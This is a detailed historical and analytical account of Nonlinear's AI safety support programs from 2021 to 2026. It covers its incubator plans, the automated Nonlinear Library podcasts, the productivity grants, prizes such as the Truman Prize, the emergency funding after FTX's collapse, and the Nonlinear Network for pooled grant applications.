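# The Nonlinear Network and Nonlinear's other AI safety support programs, 2021 to 2026

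## Nonlinear's strategy of starting and supporting AI safety projects, 2021 to 2022

Nonlinear (The Nonlinear Fund) is a small nonprofit that started projects for the AI safety field and supported people working in it, but did no safety research itself. In April 2023 it opened the Nonlinear Network, through which applicants could send one grant application to dozens of private donors, who each decided independently whether to fund it.

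### The field and its funders

AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023), which raises money for this work, lists its areas as technical research, policy, and training new people for both. Some people use "AI safety" to mean only the technical part, while others include policy and strategy.

Many of those who worried about the problem in 2021 came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. A large part of the movement accepted longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do now. EA members debate on the EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism develops, and on LessWrong, a group blog that has covered AI for longer and in more technical depth. Readers of both sites vote on posts and comments. Some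 EA members earn to give, meaning they take well-paid work so that they can donate much of their income.

Most of the money came from a handful of grantmakers. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest, drew mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes small grants, many to individuals. In the eleven months to March 2024 it paid out about $5.4 million in 141 grants, an average of $38,000, according to a payout report on ivy.fm's *Podcasts about ltff*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The crypto exchange FTX financed the Future Fund, which planned at its launch in February 2022 to give away at least $100 million that year. FTX collapsed that November, leaving grants unpaid.

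### The March 2021 plan

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz launched Nonlinear on the EA Forum on March 18, 2021. The announcement, *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*, is cited as Spartz (2021) because Woods's posts there now appear under the name Kat Spartz. Woods had co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which picks ideas for new charities in global poverty and animal welfare and finds people to run them. The Foresight Institute, introducing a later talk by Woods, credited Charity Entrepreneurship with 18 charities. Emerson Spartz had made a career of websites, starting with a Harry Potter fan site at age twelve, and worked for Nonlinear part time.

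They proposed to choose projects using Charity Entrepreneurship's spreadsheet method. Analysts list as many ideas as they can in rows and the most important criteria, such as cost-effectiveness, in columns. Then they fill in the table, look for facts that would rule an idea out, and compare the remaining ideas. Woods added in the comments that Nonlinear would begin by asking existing safety organizations what they wanted done. Advisers would check the results for dangers the analysts had missed. The first five advisers were Jonas Vollmer, Spencer Greenberg, Alex Zhu, Robert Miles and David Moss. Nonlinear would then carry out the best ideas through grants, requests for proposals or advocacy, or by incubating them itself.

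It is unclear how well the method works for AI safety. A spreadsheet entry for a charity that vaccinates children can include costs per child and trial results, but most entries for AI safety projects would have been based on opinion. Mistakes might also have taken a long time to correct. One reader, Brian Tan, guessed that it takes two years or more to tell whether technical research has worked.

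The requests for proposals, which are a bit like job advertisements for organizations, were the more distinctive part. Woods gave the example of a program officer at a large foundation who has a good idea and plenty of money but nobody to fund, because no group is working on the idea, or only a weak one is. The officer could quit to do the work, which would waste an influential job, or try to persuade an existing organization to do it, which is awkward. Ordinary grantmaking offers no other option, because funders choose among projects that already exist.

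In a request for proposals, the officer publishes the idea and the amount the funder will pay. In Woods's example, Nonlinear offers up to $200,000 to the right team or teams. Organizations that didn't know the funder was interested can then apply, and so can individuals who didn't already have a project. Each applicant sends a plan, some evidence of competence and a budget. The funder interviews the best applicants, chooses one, and then checks in perhaps once a month or once a year.

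This depends on having the $200,000, a competent team that is free and willing to move for the money, and a funder who can recognize a good proposal. Nonlinear had one donor at the time and no timetable for its requests, and it seems never to have published a request on that scale. A commenter, MichaelA, pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund was also interested in more active grantmaking. Another reader asked what advantage Nonlinear would have over that fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Woods didn't answer that question in the thread, or one about the size of the planned grants.

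### Objections at the launch

The most popular comment, by Brian Tan, scored 85 points, compared with 71 for the announcement. Tan wrote that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research, and asked how they expected to rank projects without one. Woods replied that there had been a miscommunication, and that Nonlinear would not do technical work and would focus on non-technical projects for the time being. She said she was studying machine learning only to talk more easily with experts, and was assembling a technical advisory board. Asked for an example of a non-technical project, she suggested an organization that would find personal assistants for leading safety researchers.

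That answers about half of the objection. Nonlinear could recruit an assistant without understanding neural networks, but deciding whose time is most worth saving requires a view on whose research is good, and ranking projects by their effect on AI risk requires much more. Nonlinear would have to rely on others for that judgment. Another commenter, Jack Malde, wondered whether it should simply let established research organizations name the projects and do the "grunt work" itself. Woods said this was part of the plan, though Nonlinear would still make its own checks.

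MichaelA worried about harm, particularly to other people's reputations and working relationships if a newcomer to a small field looked naive or slapdash. Woods wrote that she lost sleep over the possibility of doing more harm than good. She said that in 2020 she had dropped a project because some experts opposed it, even though their reasons had not convinced her, and that she intended to keep taking that approach.

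MichaelA welcomed this as a defense against the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many people can each act alone, a harmful action can happen if just one of them misjudges it. A drawback is that experts are sometimes wrong about unusual ideas. The defense also depended on the founders' good intentions, because the announcement did not give the advisers a veto. Woods noted that no project will ever have everyone's approval.

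### The case for an incubator

By 2022 Nonlinear was describing itself chiefly as an incubator, an organization that chooses a project idea, finds founders for it, and connects them with mentors and money. On its charity page at Manifold Markets, a prediction-market site, Nonlinear said that tens of thousands of people were working full time to make AI powerful, and around one hundred to make it safe. It argued that funding and talent were plentiful, but there were too few charities to spend the money and create jobs. Nonlinear proposed launching "dozens of high impact charities" to solve both problems, with the goal of having ten times as many talented people working on longtermism. To show how much one founder could do, it gave the example of someone who starts an organization and hires 100 people new to AI safety, which would double the number working on the problem.

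The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that all 100 recruits would otherwise have stayed out of the field and that the founder would not have started the organization anyway. It also counts a new recruit the same as an experienced researcher. It assumes the new charity would be as large as the entire existing field, which by Nonlinear's own figure had about 100 people across all its organizations. The page gives that figure for AI safety but then shifts to longtermism, a wider group, without giving a figure for it.

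In Spartz (2022), *EA needs a hiring agency and Nonlinear will fund you to start one*, Woods offered founders wages of $30,000 to $150,000 for a year. At those rates, 100 employees would cost $3 million to $15 million a year before other expenses, and going from 100 people to 1,000 would add $27 million to $135 million a year. For comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* put the total for all applicants in its next round at $5 million to $10 million. "Lots of funding" was a fair description only if it included funders on the scale of Open Philanthropy or the Future Fund, and the Future Fund was gone before the end of 2022.

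A more modest version of the argument still holds despite these objections. If funding is available and able people can't find jobs, a few extra organizations of five or ten people would help, even if none of them doubles anything. Nonlinear's first projects give some evidence of whether it could produce such organizations.

### The first projects

Nonlinear's page listed three: the Nonlinear Library, which turned forum posts into podcasts, a hiring agency, and a housing exchange called EA Houses.

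The hiring agency grew out of the personal assistants that Woods had mentioned at the launch. In January 2022 Emerson Spartz published what Nonlinear called a request for founders, similar to a request for proposals. The successful applicant would get up to a year's salary and one to six months of mentoring by Woods and Spartz, daily at first and then less often. Woods wrote that hiring one employee often takes an organization more than 200 hours, and that most researchers have never hired anybody, so they go without help. An agency could learn to spot good assistants with practice. Existing services did not meet the need: one recruited only for a few academic institutes, another supplied only remote assistants, and 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity, had stopped recruiting.

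Woods illustrated the benefit with an example that Woods called extremely oversimplified. If an assistant raises a researcher's output by 10%, then giving assistants to the ten best researchers adds as much as one more top researcher. The 10% was an assumption, and even if it holds, the field pays ten salaries for one top researcher's worth of work. That is a bargain only if ten ordinary researchers hired instead would add less.

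Open Philanthropy gave $15,000 toward incubating the agency. Nonlinear's first choice of founder left for another career, and three other finalists took up the idea together. Woods announced the new founders in April 2022. They named the agency High Impact Recruitment and offered a broader service than originally planned, from advertising jobs and screening candidates to teaching organizations how to hire, with a focus on longtermist projects. The founders stopped working together after some months, shortly before FTX collapsed. In January 2026, a reader who was considering a similar service and had concluded that "nothing stuck" asked on the old post what had gone wrong.

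EA Houses lasted longer and cost almost nothing. Woods (2022), in *EA Houses*, presented it that April as an Airbnb-like experiment. Hosts listed spare rooms in a public spreadsheet, people who needed a room wrote to them, and the hosts chose the guests they thought would do the most good. Rooms could be free, cheap, or offered in exchange for help such as looking after a dog. Someone who could never make a $50,000 grant might still save another person from paying rent. Emerson Spartz's parents offered a bedroom near Chicago, and the two founders offered their ten-person beach house in Puerto Rico for the half of the year they spent elsewhere.

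Jonas Vollmer, one of the advisers from the launch, asked whether Nonlinear had any way of removing people with a record of unwanted sexual advances. Emerson Spartz answered that there was "light touch curation" and that he would welcome warnings. That is not much screening for a scheme in which strangers sleep in each other's homes. Another reader doubted that the program would make much difference, because he thought the Long-Term Future Fund would pay for all the suggested uses anyway if the guest was good enough.

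Nonlinear did not count the stays, so it is impossible to say how much difference the rooms made. When asked in January 2024, Woods said that a few people had told her they used the list a lot, and that monitoring wasn't worth setting up for something with virtually no running costs. That is a defensible choice for a spreadsheet. Hosts were still reporting guests in September and October 2025, including a host in London who had received visitors for several years. At least one guest was not the kind the list was intended for. *EA Houses: a Positive Testimonial* is by someone who worked remotely outside EA, was trying out cities to live in, and had at first assumed the list was for other people.

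### What became of the incubator

The Manifold page said more details of the incubation program would follow "soon". The January 2022 call appears to be the only one for founders that Nonlinear published, and there is no sign that the dozens of charities were started. Ozy Brennan, a blogger who later reviewed the dispute over Nonlinear's conduct, asked Woods how many people had gone through the program. Woods counted five: the three at High Impact Recruitment, Alexandra Bos, and an employee whose status as a founder became part of that dispute.

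Bos went on to run Catalyze, an incubator for AI safety organizations, which introduced 11 organizations from its London program of winter 2024/25. She has said that regular coaching calls with Woods were very helpful, but that she saw no real similarity between Catalyze and Nonlinear "apart from both naming ourselves 'incubators'". Nonlinear can fairly claim to have helped Bos as a founder, but hardly to have helped the 11 organizations. Charity Entrepreneurship's program, which was Nonlinear's model, was still running in December 2025, when Ambitious Impact's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025) introduced its latest group, which shared $696,000 in seed money.

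### Nonlinear's own money

At the launch, Woods said a single, unnamed donor was paying for everything. Brennan describes Emerson Spartz as Nonlinear's primary funder. Larger outside grants followed in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $599,000 from Jaan Tallinn for general support, the third-largest sum on its published list for that round. Five recommenders estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each of them. The process favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so the grant doesn't show that all five were excited about Nonlinear, though none of them used the option to publicly disown the grant.

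The EA Forum wiki entry *Nonlinear* lists another grant, $250,000 from the Future Fund. With Open Philanthropy's $15,000, the three grants total about $864,000, enough to pay between six and 29 people for one year at the salaries Nonlinear had offered its founders.

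## The Library, the Support Fund and Superlinear prizes, 2021 to 2022

The incubator needed founders to take over each idea, but Nonlinear ran its other early programs itself. These were the Nonlinear Library, the Support Fund and Superlinear. The Support Fund paid for therapy, courses and similar help for people working in AI safety, and Superlinear offered prizes.

### How the Library worked

Nonlinear launched the Library in October 2021 because it thought too few people read the research EA members were already producing. It wrote that even the top posts reached only a small part of the community, and that researchers generally prefer doing more research to promoting finished work. People could listen while commuting or doing chores, but there were few EA podcasts and many had stopped. The text-to-speech apps Woods had tried crashed, lost the listener's place, or made people pick a new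 article every few minutes.

Software did nearly all of the Library's work. Each day it collected new posts with vote scores of at least 25 on the EA Forum or 30 on LessWrong. It also collected posts from the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research, where Nonlinear set no minimum score because there were so few posts. A synthetic voice read each post, and Nonlinear released the recordings as free podcast episodes, playable in ordinary podcast apps.

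Nonlinear estimated that an automated episode cost about $1, compared with at least $30 for one read by a hired reader. It thought human readers would record perhaps seven articles a week and need constant supervision. An automatic system also fitted its preference for "passive impact", meaning projects that take effort to set up and then mostly run themselves.

A commenter on Nonlinear's announcement, citing the podcast index Listen Notes, reported 5,791 episodes in two years, or about eight a day. At Nonlinear's prices, that many episodes would cost roughly $5,800 with synthetic speech or $174,000 with human readers, though the first figure presumably excludes the staff time spent building the system and fixing its errors.

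### The case for more readers

The launch post illustrated the benefit with numbers it called purely hypothetical. A researcher spends 100 hours on a report that is relevant to 1,000 people, and each one who reads it produces $1,000 worth of good. The report gets 500 views on the EA Forum, but only 20% of visitors finish it, so 100 readers produce $100,000 of good, or $1,000 per hour of work. An hour of promotion then brings in another 100 readers, and the Library brings in 100 listeners with no extra work. The total rises to $300,000 for 101 hours, nearly three times as much per hour.

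Most of this estimate depends on assuming that the listeners would not have read the report anyway. If half of them would have, the Library adds $50,000 instead of $100,000. The example also uses the same $1,000 value for someone who half-follows a report while washing up as for someone who reads it at a desk. And $1,000 per reader is high. If a typical forum post were worth close to that, finding it more readers would be one of the best investments available.

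Nonlinear also made an argument that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A few pieces of research matter far more than the rest, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones, but raising the readership of everything raises theirs too. Nonlinear suggested that adding 1% to the EA Forum's readers would probably do more than adding 50% to one researcher's. This is true if the forum has more than 50 times as many readers as the researcher, which is very likely for nearly every author.

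Forum posts may not have been the best material to convert. A commenter called eca, who had thought of building something similar, argued that if a small number of people do most of the valuable work, audio is best used to keep those people informed. He suspected that leading AI safety researchers would rather hear academic papers than forum posts, and would want to choose which ones. Papers are harder to convert because of their formatting. The Library selected posts by votes, which gave listeners what forum readers had liked at almost no cost to Nonlinear, but eca's version might have been worth more per listener.

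### Listeners and their complaints

The Library had some devoted users. One said after three months that it had replaced most of their "more vapid listening" and let them get through an extra 10 to 20 hours of content a week. Another had listened to six posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep. Both liked the service enough to write in, so their comments are weak evidence about the average subscriber. When Nonlinear announced new features on LessWrong, an author asked it to publish listening figures, but it seems never to have done so.

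The number of episodes in the Library also put people off. One LessWrong user, who subscribed to a few dozen podcasts, said the Library released so many episodes that they crowded out the other shows, and unsubscribed after a couple of months. An EA Forum reader with a milder form of the same problem asked for a feed without the LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts. Another user offered to build one if enough people voted for the idea.

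Nonlinear later released a separate feed for each forum, "by popular demand". That helped people who followed only one site, but anyone who wanted the two or three best LessWrong posts of the week still had to pick them out. The listener who unsubscribed had seen a conflict between making a good podcast and turning everything on a site into audio, and Nonlinear had mostly done the latter.

The same update introduced "top of all time" playlists, with around 400 of the most upvoted posts from each site. Nonlinear thought they would be useful to newcomers. One LessWrong reader wasn't sure the format worked, since the site's top four posts included a list of textbooks and the preface to a book.

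Other complaints were about quality. Some episodes contained only the 22 seconds of introduction and closing, and the voice pronounced "EA" as a sort of long wail. The most common request was for a link to the original post, so that listeners could read the comments or vote. Woods said links were surprisingly difficult to add to the main feed, although most of the newer feeds had them. The EA Forum feed was still active in March 2024, when it carried a reading of Munn's *Invest in ACX Grants projects!* (2024).

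### Whether to ask the authors

Nonlinear didn't ask authors before converting their posts. Authors who objected could fill in a form to remove one article or exclude all their work. Woods argued that more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled to reach more people, and that the "<0.01%" who weren't could opt out. One reader, Linch, noted that 99.9% leaves 0.1%, not 0.01%. Another commenter noted that at least one person in the thread had objected, which was already more than 0.01% because the EA Forum had fewer than 10,000 authors.

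Several people thought that Nonlinear was infringing copyright. Others replied that only the authors could sue, so it would be fine if the authors were happy. One commenter was uneasy about someone turning their posts into a podcast but comfortable with a browser extension that reads any page aloud, and concluded that the Library was close to an early version of such an extension. The comparison is reasonable for the listener's experience, but an extension doesn't publish a copy under somebody else's name.

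Woods said that if Nonlinear had to ask each person, the project "just wouldn't feasibly happen". Alex Lawsen suggested having the software message each author and convert the post once they answered "yes". Another reader said they would accidentally leave at least 20% of such messages unanswered. If that is typical, the Library would have lost about a fifth of its willing authors by asking first, a real loss but far from enough to make the project impossible.

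The opt-out then failed for an author with the username khorton, who had told Woods that a form wasn't good enough but submitted it anyway. She later found her posts on Spotify. Woods apologized within minutes and had them taken down. She explained that the main feed automatically filtered out authors who had opted out, but the new playlists were one-off collections that didn't use the same code. Nonlinear added a check to its template for making new channels. Another commenter guessed that fewer than five people had opted out and that excluding them would take about three lines of code, which makes the mistake look careless, though not malicious.

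In October 2022 the EA Forum announced that new posts would carry a Creative Commons license, which lets others reuse a text on stated conditions. This settled most of the legal question about reusing them.

### The Support Fund

The Library was meant to make people better informed, while the Support Fund was meant to make those already working in AI safety more productive. The hiring agency's assistants would have served the same purpose as the fund, but the fund made smaller purchases. Its grants, which Nonlinear called "productivity grants", could pay for therapy, child care, coaching, books, classes, workshops and consultants. The consultants could advise people on how to do their work better, but the fund would not pay contractors to do the work for them.

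Applicants had to meet two main conditions. Their employer could not already be paying for the service, and they had to earn less than $100,000 if they wanted therapy or child care. The other services had no income limit. Everyone who met the conditions qualified, and Nonlinear paid in the order applications arrived.

The Support Fund only had to check whether each person was eligible. The funder of a competitive grant compares applications and pays for those that look best, so applicants have a reason to spend days on a proposal and the funder needs people who can judge it. Checking only eligibility saves time on both sides, and applicants don't have to convince a panel that they need therapy more than someone else does.

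One drawback is that the money goes to whoever applies early. If a fund of $50,000 pays $5,000 for each person's coaching, the first ten applicants get everything they asked for and the eleventh gets nothing, even if she is the best researcher among them. This works well while there is enough money for every applicant, but the selection gets steadily worse as applications exceed what the fund can cover.

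If the fund buys a $4,000 course for someone who earns $80,000, the course costs 5% of their salary, so it needs to raise their output by roughly 5% for a year to do as well as spending the money on more staff. That seems plausible for therapy that gets someone out of a depression, and less so for a stack of books. The comparison assumes that the person wouldn't have bought the course without the fund.

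The two conditions partly solve that problem. The employer rule stops the fund from replacing money that employers were already spending, although it also gives them a reason not to start paying for these things themselves. The income limit applies to therapy and child care, which people often buy for themselves, and excludes those most able to afford them. The limit is crude, because $100,000 buys much more in some cities than in others and someone earning slightly more than that gets nothing.

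Nonlinear doesn't seem to have published the fund's budget or the number of people it paid. *Funding opportunity for personal professional development* shows that by March 2024 people were applying to the Nonlinear Network for coaching and therapy instead.

### Superlinear and paying for results

Superlinear was a website for prizes. Emerson Spartz had tried the idea on a small scale in November 2021, when he offered $1,000 to anyone who could think of a good bounty related to existential risk. The offer appears in the EA Forum's list of closed bounties, *bounty closed*.

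With a grant, the funder judges whether the applicant is likely to succeed, pays upfront, and loses the money if the project fails. With a prize, the funder pays only after seeing the result, so the winner doesn't need a good CV or any experience of applying for funding. The entrants bear the risk of failure instead. If twenty people each spend a week on a contest with one $10,000 award, the funder gets twenty weeks of work and nineteen people get nothing. Prizes therefore suit short tasks that people can do in their spare time, but are a poor way to cover someone's rent during a year of research.

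Nonlinear thought this suited the EA movement. Its announcement, *The $100,000 Truman Prize* (2022), estimated that hundreds of people worked for EA organizations, while thousands more followed the movement online and could contribute directly if there were enough prizes. Visitors to Superlinear could compete for a prize, propose one, or add money to an existing pool. Nonlinear hoped that funders would eventually be able to browse more than 1,000 prizes.

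It also advertised a $500,000 prize fund. At least ten "regrantors", people who give away a fund's money on their own judgment, would each receive up to $50,000 to spend on the prizes they thought best. The fund was more than half as large as the $864,000 in outside grants to Nonlinear described above, and the announcement didn't include the source of the money.

### The Truman Prize

The Truman Prize, which Nonlinear announced in September 2022, was for people who had given up credit to do more good. Its name came from a remark attributed to Harry Truman about how much one can accomplish without caring who gets the credit. David Manheim had the idea for the prize. The eight judges included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Julia Wise and Spencer Greenberg, one of Nonlinear's first advisers. The pool was $100,000, and individual awards were $5,000 to $10,000.

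In Nonlinear's main example, Sam makes a breakthrough and lets a politician present it as their own, because more people will accept it that way. Anyone who knows what happened can nominate Sam. If the nomination looks promising, Superlinear passes it to a judge who knows the field, and that judge picks two other people, who needn't be on the committee. The three check the story, decide on the award, and choose how much to reveal. Sam gets $10,000. The public might learn only that the three gave money to an undisclosed recipient for undisclosed work, perhaps with a promise to name the recipient in five years. The names of the three are always public.

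Many commenters misread the title. One protested that the prize was worth two years' salary, and others said "$100,000 prize" was not a fair description of a pool that would be split into much smaller awards. Nonlinear changed the description to "prize pool".

A longer argument about the prize's name began with a commenter called Ryan, who thought it was somewhat "shifty" to use Truman's name without his family's permission. He also warned that a prize loses prestige if it later has to change its name. He had sent Nonlinear this criticism a couple of weeks before posting it. Drew Spartz, who worked on Superlinear, answered that descendants were unlikely to find out, mind or complain, and that Nonlinear would rename the prize if any did complain. Another defender found no estate that could have given permission. Ryan's worry looks small in hindsight, mainly because so few people heard of the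 prize.

Another of Nonlinear's examples, Greg, is a government employee who quietly helps to start a controversial field of research. Commenters pointed out that many countries restrict gifts to officials. Drew Spartz added that Greg could be paid after leaving his job, but a reader replied that a promise of future money can still look like a bribe and might endanger a security clearance. In the final wording, Nonlinear would pay "in accordance with local laws", and Drew Spartz said it had always intended to take legal advice.

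One commenter opposed the whole idea, arguing that it rewarded deception. In his reading of the examples, Sam's politician lies to the public, Greg avoids scrutiny by voters, and an organization misleads its donors and partners by hiding the involvement of Max, who has a criminal record. Defenders answered that the judges would reward good deeds and, if anything, would expose an organization that was hiding bad ones. The critic was not reassured, because the judges would presumably follow the examples, and he objected to most of them.

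The critic was right that outsiders would have had little evidence to judge by. If three people vouch for an unnamed person's unnamed project, a reader can only decide whether to trust the three. But the examples differ. Morgan has recurring depression and hands her projects to people better placed to finish them. She deceives nobody, and the judges would have named both her and the projects.

The prize also seems unlikely to have changed what people did. One reader doubted that the chance of winning $5,000 to $10,000 would persuade many people to keep their ideas to themselves. A defender replied that the prize was meant to encourage a norm, and that some people might give up credit after seeing others honored for doing so. That would require people to see the awards, but the prize was for work that nobody could discuss publicly.

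There is no public sign that anyone won. Under the rules, the people who approved each award were to be named, so even an award to a secret winner should have left some trace.

### The Most Important Century prize

*Announcing The Most Important Century Writing Prize* (Michel and Drew Spartz, 2022) offered $500 for essays about a series of posts by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The series argues that this could be the most important century in human history, largely because of AI. Neither Karnofsky nor Open Philanthropy had endorsed the prize.

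An entry had to be at least about 1,000 words and criticize, extend or otherwise engage with the series. One model for entrants was an essay in which Dwarkesh Patel proposed a future that Karnofsky had left out, where growth neither explodes nor collapses but simmers. There was no deadline. Entrants could submit several essays but win only once. Anyone unsure about an idea could email a paragraph describing it and get an answer within about a week.

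Unusually, every entry that engaged meaningfully and in good faith would win. Michel and Spartz expected to pay for the majority of sincere attempts. This made the prize more like a magazine's fee for articles than a contest, and it removed most of the risk that entrants normally bear. At the minimum length, $500 came to 50 cents a word. The disadvantage for the funder was that it had to pay for mediocre entries as well as good ones and couldn't know the total in advance. A hundred acceptable essays would have cost $50,000, although Nonlinear kept the right to change the amount.

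The EA Forum's experience already gave reason for caution about paying for forum writing. The Forum had awarded its own prize for three years before ending it in 2021. *EA Forum Prize*, the announcement of the last winners, reported that the prize's effect had been hard to determine and that it didn't seem to be a strong incentive for most authors. That prize rewarded posts people had already written, as the Truman Prize would have rewarded good deeds already done. Offering $500 for a particular kind of essay is more likely to get someone to write, so the Forum's experience is weaker evidence against such an offer.

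The number of people who did so is unknown, because Nonlinear doesn't seem to have published a list of winners. Other organizations did publish theirs. For example, Open Philanthropy named the winners of its *Cause Exploration Prizes*, a contest of the same period that asked people to suggest new areas for it to fund. The contest drew more than 150 good-faith entries, which Open Philanthropy made available to read.

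### Three ways of helping

The Library spread existing information, the Support Fund tried to make people already in the field more productive, and Superlinear paid for specific results, often from people outside the field. None of the three required Nonlinear to judge research itself, which readers had pointed out as a weakness of the organization when it launched. The Library selected episodes by Forum votes, the Support Fund used fixed rules for who could use it, and Superlinear brought in judges for its most ambitious prize.

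Delegating these decisions was sensible, but it worked best where a bad choice did little harm. A dull post cost the Library a dollar, and listeners could skip it. The Support Fund could waste thousands of dollars on one person, and a badly chosen Truman winner could have embarrassed both the judges and Nonlinear. Of the three programs, only the Library has much public evidence of use. A person who wanted $40,000 to spend six months on research could get little from any of them.

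## From emergency grants to the Nonlinear Network, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, people could ask the Future Fund for that kind of money until its backer, FTX, collapsed in November. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the collapse left customers, investors and lenders short by more than $11 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

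The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted their open letter, which apologized for the "many committed grants" the fund would probably be unable to honor. Some charities had expanded because of those promises. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 250*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that FTX had asked charities what they could do with two or ten times as much money, then told them to go ahead. He invited donors who wanted to help to email him, though he expected to replace only a few percent of the missing money.

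### The Emergency Fund

On November 13, Nonlinear offered its own help, inviting Future Fund grantees to apply for bridge grants of less than $10,000 (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). A bridge grant is a small, fast grant that supports someone until a larger funder can decide. The application form took under ten minutes, and Nonlinear modeled the program on Fast Grants, which dated from the Covid pandemic.

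The larger funder here was probably Open Philanthropy. Its *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* promised quick answers to urgent requests, but said others could take six weeks or more. It also warned that Open Philanthropy's standards were rising and that it might turn down a sizeable share of applicants. A researcher with rent due could use a few thousand dollars from Nonlinear while waiting for an answer and, if rejected, would have had some time to look for other work.

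By December 4, Nonlinear had received about 40 applications and approved about ten of the most urgent. The figures come from Minh Nguyen, an intern who was defending Nonlinear against complaints about its conduct. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week, and one within three days. Nguyen said Nonlinear prioritized personal emergencies and projects that would otherwise have to stop.

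None of the money was to come from FTX. Drew Spartz said Nonlinear was using its operating budget, and donors who were earning to give added more. Nguyen wrote that Nonlinear had itself lost $250,000 of Future Fund money, but Drew Spartz listed the Future Fund among the sources that had already paid Nonlinear, so it is unclear how much of the recorded $250,000 grant Nonlinear received.

Some readers worried about clawbacks, in which a bankruptcy estate demands back money that the failed company paid out. One gave the example of a charity that receives $100 from FTX, spends $50, and then gets $10 in emergency funding. If the estate demands the full $100, the charity could lose the emergency money too. Another reader pointed out that clawbacks take months or years, and a bridge grant should be spent long before then.

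Nonlinear then shared the applications with donors, which shaped its later work. Alexander put it in touch with a few dozen donors, and Nonlinear copied the applications of everyone who consented into an Airtable, a shared online database, that around 30 donors could read. The donors discussed the applications on Slack and helped each other check them. After seeing Nonlinear's recommendations, some donors, including Alexander, preferred to let it decide. Together, the donors paid out roughly $500,000.

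### What sharing the applications added

Nonlinear concluded that sharing had "possibly" led to four times as many people getting money and ten times as much in donations. If so, Nonlinear would have paid out about $50,000 without sharing, and sharing made the average grant 2.5 times larger. For example, if Nonlinear alone would have given ten people $5,000 each, then 40 people received an average of $12,500. That is above the original $10,000 limit, so on these figures some donors were providing more than bridge funding.

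There was no comparison group, so the estimate is a guess about what would otherwise have happened. Nonlinear didn't report outcomes for the applicants who refused to have their applications shared. Even with that data, comparing them with the other applicants could mislead, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The estimate also compares sharing with Nonlinear acting alone, even though applicants could seek money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was taking applications from the same people, and the *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022) listed the AI Safety Microgrants round as another source of emergency money. Many of the donors had come forward because they wanted to help, and some would presumably have given the money to somebody else otherwise. The gain to the field was therefore probably well below the $450,000 that the estimate implies, although getting money to people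 within days had some value even if they would have received it later.

### How the Network worked

The Network extended the arrangement from emergencies to ordinary AI safety projects. *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (KatSpartz, Spartz and Spartz, 2023) announced it on April 12, 2023. Nonlinear had spoken to dozens of people who were earning to give, many of whom wanted to support AI safety but didn't know where to find projects. People with projects often knew of only one or two funders, and many gave up before applying because raising money seemed too hard.

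Applicants who had already applied to another EA funder could paste the same application into Nonlinear's form, even if that funder had not yet replied. Research, forecasting, recruiting people to the field and paying for one's own training all qualified. Applicants could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to several million. Nonlinear moved the deadline from May 17 to May 24 because the first date clashed with the deadline for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

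Donors applied separately to join the round. Nonlinear would give each donor access to a database of applications that matched their interests, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Donors could write directly to applicants whose projects they liked or ask Nonlinear to coordinate, and they could ignore the rest, which avoided awkward rejections. Nonlinear reported about 30 donors in its LessWrong announcement and about 50 in the EA Forum version.

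Pasting an application saves time only for people who have already written one. Interview notes from Manifold Markets describe a Stanford master's student who was applying for research money for the first time. The student chose the Network because the application seemed simple, the deadline was convenient, and the donors seemed more varied than the usual funders. Planning the project took about 20 hours and estimating the cost took less than one, so a shorter form would have saved this applicant very little time.

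Nonlinear stressed that it made no funding decisions, but it controlled who could join and which applications each donor saw. A commenter on Nonlinear's *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* wanted a tool that anyone could inspect, such as open-source software, so that Nonlinear could not interfere in who applied to whom. An applicant whom no donor contacted could not tell whether 50 people had read the proposal or none had.

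### The case for many judges

Woods mainly argued that even the best funders make many mistakes. She said AI safety projects are more like startups than bridges. A few experts can reliably choose a bridge builder, because everyone can see which bridges stand up. Y Combinator, a leading startup investor, misses many good companies, and most of its investments fail, even though it eventually finds out which ones made money. Funders of AI safety may never find out whether a project helped.

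She added that a large funder often has only one person review an application, and that person might be tired, hungry or unfamiliar with the subject. A reviewer who has spent a career in universities may judge academics well but entrepreneurs badly. Large funders also tend to neglect small grants, since checking a $5,000 request can take almost as long as checking one for $50,000, but a private donor with $5,000 to give has no such reason to pass over them.

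Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds (which included the Long-Term Future Fund), doubted that many good projects were going unfunded. In a Facebook exchange that forum user Akash reposted as *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Parikh asked for examples from the past year. He thought existing funders were already reaching the point where much of what they rejected was harmful or had little upside.

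Woods said the most common case was someone who received part of what they needed, but she didn't name any projects in the part of her answer that Akash copied. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for EA Funds, wrote that funders had raised their standards over the past year and were now turning down some grants he was confident would do good. He also wanted another organization for testing AI models, and salaries of around $150,000 for independent researchers.

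Nonlinear's announcement partly supported Parikh's view. In it, Nonlinear encouraged people to apply on the grounds that large funders had complained of too few applications and that many approved more than half of those they received. If that was true, the shortage was at least partly a shortage of applicants. The Network could still help by attracting people who would never have applied to a large funder. Akash thought this had been the main benefit of FTX's regranting program, but that program sent people out to look for projects, while the Network mostly waited for applications.

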